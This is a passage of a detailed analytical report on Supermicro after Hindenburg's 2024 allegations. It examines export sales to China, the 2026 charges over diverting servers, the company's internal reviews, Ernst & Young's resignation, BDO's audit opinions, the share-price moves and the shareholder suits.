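The report's main allegation about China concerns Supermicro's disclosed sales to its joint venture with Fiberhome, a Chinese state-controlled telecoms group. Supermicro agreed to form the venture in 2016 and took a 30% stake. BIS put Fiberhome on the Entity List in 2020, accusing it of complicity in the repression and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Over the next three fiscal years Supermicro sold the venture $196.4 million of components, with sales peaking at $121 million in fiscal 2022.

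Supermicro's defence is that the government had listed its partner, Fiberhome, but not the venture. During those years the Entity List did not automatically cover separate companies owned by a listed one, so the defence holds except for any goods that Supermicro knew the venture would pass on to Fiberhome. Fiberhome held 70% of the venture, which gave Supermicro good reason to check, but Hindenburg did not trace any components to Fiberhome.

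According to a Chinese database of company notices, the venture won a November 2021 tender to supply servers to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that OFAC had sanctioned 16 months earlier. Those sanctions bar Americans from providing goods to the Corps, directly or for its benefit. If Supermicro supplied parts knowing they were for this contract, the venture's absence from the Entity List would be no defence. Hindenburg could not find out what the contract was worth, what equipment it covered or whether any of it came from Supermicro.

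Supermicro told investors that its partner was on the list, but did not name Fiberhome in its US filings or explain the listing. In a 2022 loan amendment, its lenders barred it from using their money to invest in or directly support the venture, a sign of commercial and reputational risk. As with Russia, there is no public official finding that the sales were illegal.

### The 2024 review and the smuggling charges

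After Hindenburg's report, a special committee that Supermicro's board had set up in August 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of goods being diverted, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. This finding counts in Supermicro's favour, but 11 transactions are a small sample compared with the 235 or more exporters in Hindenburg's data.

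Criminal charges filed in March 2026 make the review less reassuring. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan accused three people of conspiring to divert Supermicro servers to China, in a scheme that had allegedly begun before the committee started work. The three were Wally Liaw, the co-founder who had left in 2018 and since returned; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside contractor. If the charges are true, either the 11 transactions did not include these sales or the reviewers failed to detect the diversion.

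This case concerns China and does not confirm Hindenburg's claims about Russia. It involves different buyers, a different route and much more advanced hardware, and Hindenburg's report did not describe the scheme.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if the company would use them itself. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Nobody had the licence required to export the servers' Nvidia chips to China.

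The buyer bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this as the value smuggled. The prosecutors' announcement also refers to "billions", but the only specific figure it gives for diverted servers is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance staff. For an audit in August 2025, they filled warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Before a US government inspector visited, cameras filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, and the defendants used some of the dummies again for the visit. Gerut also reports an allegation that Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to carry out a check in 2024. When new export rules were due in May 2025, Liaw allegedly texted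 the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, AsiaOne reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that there was a diversion scheme, but it does not establish whether Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, took part. The judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, Rubenfeld reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

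Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Liang (2026), in *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang*, wrote that the company appeared to have "been a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the three men. The allegation that they fooled its compliance team supports his account. But Liaw was a director and senior vice president, and the sales brought Supermicro revenue. US law can hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, so Liang's description does not settle whether Supermicro is responsible.

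### The company's inquiry and the open investigations

Two independent directors led a second internal inquiry, which ended in August 2026. With an outside law firm and forensic accountants, they examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers who had bought restricted products. They found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. Circuit Magazine reports that they found some staff had failed to apply export controls properly, and that Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development.

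The directors found no evidence that Supermicro had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or places, according to Webull's *Super Micro Board Clears Management in Export Probe, Takes Compliance Actions*. That finding does not rule out sales to a middleman who secretly forwards the servers, or the kind of trade that Hindenburg described in Russia. The finding about "current" management also does not cover Liaw, who had resigned.

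In a separate case that month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including two former Supermicro employees and an Nvidia manager, over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and that an attempt to send another 56 failed, ABC News reported in *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Supermicro says the arrests resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. In May it had announced that it was helping them stop a diversion of its servers (Supermicro, 2026).

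The American investigation continues. Gerut reports that the grand jury subpoenaed Supermicro for material on Liaw and the others named in the indictment, and that the SEC has demanded documents about customers, including the Southeast Asian buyer.

In November 2026, Manhattan prosecutors were also reported to be examining whether businesses linked to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, had helped smuggle Supermicro servers into China (Duprey, 2026, *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal*). Supermicro replied that Megaspeed had never been a customer, which doesn't rule out purchases through someone else. It also said that it had answered every request from Singapore, but the country's home affairs ministry described Supermicro's cooperation as "limited". On 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation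 of Megaspeed in a statement that did not mention Supermicro.

By early December prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia, which they are treating as a witness. They want information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro products, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

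## Supermicro's rebuttal, the share price and the audit

Supermicro at first refused to discuss Hindenburg's report, saying that it "does not comment on rumors and speculation", according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay*. On 3 September 2024, a week after the report was published, Charles Liang wrote in a letter to customers and partners that it contained "false or inaccurate statements", without identifying them, and presented public information in a misleading way. He said the company would respond "in due course".

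Liang used most of the letter to assure customers that production and support were running normally. He also repeated that Supermicro expected no material change to its fiscal 2024 results, which it had announced before the audit was complete.

More specific answers came from a board committee in December 2024 and from later annual reports. They cover revenue, related parties, rehired staff and exports, but do not address Hindenburg's allegations one by one.

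### What moved the share price

Supermicro's shares peaked at $1,229 on 8 March 2024 and had lost more than half their value before Hindenburg published its report. Adjusted for the ten-for-one share split at the start of October 2024, the peak was $122.90.

| Date | News | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2024 | Hindenburg publishes its report | Down as much as 8.7% during the day, about 2.6% at the close |
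| 28 August 2024 | Supermicro delays its annual report | Down about 25% at midday, about 19% at the close |
| 26 September 2024 | Newspapers report a Justice Department inquiry | Down about 12% |
| 30 October 2024 | Supermicro discloses its auditor's resignation | Down about 33% |
| 2 December 2024 | The special committee reports no misconduct | Up about 29% |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors charge Wally Liaw and two others | Down about 33% |

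The report's own effect is clearest on the first day. The shares fell 8.7% (Bloomberg, 2024) but recovered most of that by the close. The loss at the close was roughly $0.9 billion, based on Hindenburg's figure of $35 billion for the company's market value. That loss includes the effect of anything else that moved the shares that day, such as trading ahead of Nvidia's results the following evening.

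The next day's fall was worth about $6.5 billion, but it is unclear how much of that the filing delay would have caused without Hindenburg's report. Supermicro's auditor had warned a month before the report that the company might not file on time, so the delay could well have happened anyway. But investors had just read an accusation of accounting manipulation, and Nasdaq had already delisted Supermicro once for missing its filings, so they probably took the delay more seriously than they would have a week earlier.

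The later share price moves are even harder to attribute to the report. The Justice Department asked for documents after the report came out, so Hindenburg may have contributed indirectly to September's fall. The auditor's complaints, however, predated the report. In October, the shares fell 33% after the auditor resigned (SiliconANGLE, *Supermicro shares plummet 33% after auditor resigns*, 2024), more than ten times the closing loss on the day the report was published.

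The committee's findings partly restored Supermicro's share price. The shares rose 29% on 2 December, according to Tech Monitor, and closed at $42, according to CFO Dive. That was still about 23% below the split-adjusted close on the day Hindenburg published its report. In March 2026 the shares fell by $10.26, according to *City of Hialeah Employees’ Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc* by BLB&G, a law firm that represents shareholders. That fall followed criminal charges over a scheme that Hindenburg had not described.

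### The auditor's resignation

Supermicro hired Ernst & Young (EY) as its auditor in March 2023, and EY's first audit was to cover the year to June 2024. In late July 2024 EY told the board's audit committee that it had concerns about governance, internal control over financial reporting, and whether the company was telling it everything it needed to know. It also said that filing the annual report on time was "at significant risk", according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant*.

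EY therefore can't have been reacting to Hindenburg's report, which came out a month later. EY and Hindenburg may still have both drawn on Bob Luong's lawsuit over Supermicro's revenue, which had been public since April.

The board responded by setting up the special committee. Fortune (2026) describes it as a committee of one, Susie Giordano, then the newest director. She worked with the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. On 28 August Supermicro said its annual report, due the next day, would be late because management needed more time to assess the company's internal controls.

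EY resigned on 24 October, partway through the audit, and Supermicro disclosed the resignation six days later. EY wrote in its letter that, because of new information, it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. It was now "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management", according to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*. AP's *Super Micro Computer’s shares plunge after accounting firm resigns* reported that EY also questioned whether the company showed a commitment to integrity and whether the board could oversee it independently of Liang.

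An auditor tests a sample of a company's transactions and relies on assurances from the company's managers for much of the rest. The managers must confirm in writing, for example, that they have disclosed every related party and every side agreement with a customer. Invoices may not show a side agreement such as a secret promise to take goods back. If the auditor stops believing the managers' assurances, it has no sound basis for signing the accounts.

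EY's resignation is better evidence of trouble at Supermicro than most of what Hindenburg collected. EY had access to internal records, gave up a large client, and had no bet on the share price. But its stated reasons concern trust and oversight, and it did not identify a false figure or an improper sale. Investors may sue an auditor over accounts that later prove wrong, so an auditor may resign on suspicions well short of proof.

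Supermicro disagreed with Ernst & Young's decision to resign and pointed out that the special committee had not finished its work. It also said it did not expect to restate any earlier results, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024).

### The special committee's findings

On 5 November 2024 Supermicro said the special committee had so far found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by management or the board. The company published the final findings on 2 December in a press release, Supermicro Announces Completion of Review by Independent Special Committee (2024). The special committee found that EY's conclusions "were not supported by the facts examined in the review" and that the audit committee had acted independently.

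*Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO* (Wollman and Ford, 2024) reports that the review covered more than 9 million documents and 68 interviews, along with long meetings with EY and with Deloitte, an earlier auditor. Cooley spent over 9,000 hours on the review and Secretariat over 2,500.

Hindenburg's most serious accounting allegation concerned revenue. The committee reviewed 52 transactions and found no problems, according to Data Center Dynamics. The strength of that evidence depends on how the reviewers chose the transactions. If 2% of Supermicro's sales were improper, a random sample of 52 would have had about a 35% chance of including none of them. If 5% were improper, the chance would have been about 7%. Reviewers who deliberately picked suspicious sales near the end of a quarter would have been more likely to find an improper one. The result therefore makes widespread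 abuse unlikely, but the review could have missed a handful of improper sales.

The committee found that Supermicro had already properly disclosed some of the related parties Hindenburg named and had no duty to disclose others. It found that the remaining one, apparently Leadtek, had become a related party only during fiscal 2024. The committee also reviewed the Russian shipments in Hindenburg's report and identified none that had broken the export rules in force at the time.

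The committee criticised Supermicro mainly over rehired staff. The company had brought back nine people who had resigned after the 2017 accounting investigation. The committee called those decisions reasonable, but Supermicro had not promptly told EY or the audit committee about them. It had also signed a consulting agreement with Howard Hideshima, its former finance chief, in June 2024 without telling EY first. The committee held David Weigand, who was both finance chief and chief compliance officer, primarily responsible, though it found no bad faith. Keeping the agreement from an auditor who was already checking the company's honesty was a serious lapse, and it helps explain why EY stopped trusting management.

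The committee recommended a new finance chief, a separate chief compliance officer, a general counsel and better training on revenue recognition. Supermicro promoted Kenneth Cheung to chief accounting officer at once, but Weigand stayed on as finance chief for another 22 months. Mark Long, a former finance chief of the data storage company Western Digital, replaced him on 14 October 2026, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026).

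Outside experts disagreed about the review. David Weber, who runs a forensic accounting programme at Salisbury University, told CFO Dive that the company had "whitewashed the allegations". He noted that most of the work was done by lawyers, who owe their duty to the client. He called on Supermicro to release the full findings. Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, thought the process looked standard and "solid".

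Giordano had just joined the board, so she had no part in the decisions under review. But she was judging her fellow directors, including Liang and his wife, and the committee had no other member to challenge her conclusions. Without the full findings, outsiders can't check which evidence she weighed or why EY, which had also met the investigators, reached the opposite view, so the next auditor's opinion was a more useful test.

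### The overdue accounts

Supermicro appointed BDO as its auditor in November 2024. On 25 February 2025 it filed the overdue annual report for fiscal 2024 and two late quarterly reports, and Nasdaq confirmed it was back in compliance. Supermicro (2025) said there were "no restatements of previously filed financial statements". That statement does not cover the unaudited results for fiscal 2024, which Supermicro had announced but not previously filed with the SEC in an annual report.

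BDO found that the accounts followed US accounting rules but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting, CFO Dive reports. The two opinions are compatible. Suppose a second employee is meant to check every large sales contract, but nobody records the checks. The control has failed, but an auditor can still read the contracts and conclude that the company booked the sales correctly.

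BDO's opinion on the accounts is the strongest evidence against Hindenburg's suggestion that Supermicro's recent revenue was unreliable. BDO knew about EY's resignation and Hindenburg's allegations, so it had good reason to be careful before signing. But audits can miss errors, and in 2019 Supermicro restated results for fiscal 2015 and 2016 that had already passed an audit. And much of what Luong alleges concerns fiscal 2021 to 2023, before the year BDO was hired to examine.

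The adverse opinion supports a narrower part of Hindenburg's case, that Supermicro had not properly repaired its controls after the SEC settlement. Supermicro first reported the material weaknesses in February 2025, and they were still unresolved on 31 March 2026. By then the company was improving its business software, adding checklists and tightening its procedures for related-party transactions. It said the new controls would have to work for some time and pass testing before it could declare the weaknesses fixed.

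According to Supermicro (2026), the board's second inquiry, which followed the smuggling charges, found no evidence that the possible diversion of servers had made earlier financial statements unreliable. That finding covers only the effect of diversion, so it has no bearing on Luong's claims.

### Investigations and shareholder suits

The Justice Department and the SEC subpoenaed Supermicro for documents in late 2024, after Hindenburg's report. *Note 13. Commitments and Contingencies*, in Supermicro's fiscal 2025 accounts, says that nobody had been charged as of August 2025, though this does not clear the company. Gerut reports that the grand jury subpoena issued after Liaw's arrest also covers the company's compliance programme and internal controls. These may include its accounting controls.

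Shareholders began suing three days after Hindenburg published. By 18 October 2024 they had filed five proposed class actions in California, accusing Supermicro, Liang and Weigand of misleading investors about the company's results and controls. The plaintiffs later dropped two of the suits. In August 2025 the court was preparing to combine the other three under a lead plaintiff, the German fund manager Universal-Investment. Supermicro also faced a class action in Ontario, where it disputed the court's jurisdiction.

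The plaintiffs in the Californian class actions have to prove that the defendants made a false or misleading statement, that they did so knowingly or recklessly, and that investors lost money when the truth emerged. Supermicro did not restate its published results, which makes it harder to show that they were false. The weaknesses it admitted in its controls may help the plaintiffs with claims about those controls. To prove losses, the plaintiffs will have to separate the causes of the share price falls in August and October 2024, which is difficult for the reasons given above.

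Eight other suits are derivative actions, in which shareholders sue directors and officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The courts have grouped them into one federal and one state case. Supermicro said in August 2025 that it was too early to estimate losses from any of this litigation.

According to Hagens Berman, another law firm that represents shareholders, a newer class action alleges that Supermicro gave investors false assurances about its export compliance and then told them only part of the truth around the time of the 2024 committee.

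### Customers, quality and margins

Hindenburg also argued that faulty servers and competition, particularly from Dell, were driving away Supermicro's customers. The GMI Cloud employee's figure of 45 problem machines out of 256 is about 18%, which would be alarming if it held across the business.

Supermicro's sales since then rule out a general exodus of customers. Revenue rose from more than $14 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $22 billion in fiscal 2025 and $39 billion in fiscal 2026. But growth slowed in the first year after the report. Sales in the quarter to June 2025 were $5.8 billion, only about 9% more than a year earlier, compared with growth of 143% in the same quarter of 2024. Some customers may have turned to Dell. Others may have been waiting for new Nvidia chips, or been reluctant to order from a company at risk of delisting. Growth then picked up, and sales reached $12.7 billion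 in the quarter to December 2025.

Rising sales can also hide a loss of market share. If a customer buys all of its 1,000 servers from Supermicro one year and 2,000 out of 5,000 the next, Supermicro's sales to that customer double while its share of the customer's orders drops to 40%. Large buyers do divide their orders. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI split the servers for its Memphis data centre between Supermicro and Dell. Revenue is also a poor guide to quality, because customers may put up with faults when the market is booming. Failure rates across many customers, or warranty costs as a share of sales, would be better measures.

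Margins fit the argument about competition better. Supermicro's gross margin was already down to 11.2% in the quarter before Hindenburg's report. The company reported margins of 9.5% a year later, 6.3% in the quarter to December 2025, 9.9% in the following quarter and 17.5% in the quarter to June 2026. The shares rose 19% the trading day after that last result, though the company's guidance pointed to lower margins ahead, according to *Super Micro Computer (NASDAQ: SMCI) Posts Margin Surprise* (Scott, 2026).

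The margin averaged about 8% across the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, roughly half its level before fiscal 2024. Supermicro may have cut prices to avoid losing customers to Dell, as Hindenburg's argument would suggest. It may also have sold more large AI systems, which carry a thin markup because Nvidia's chips make up much of their cost.
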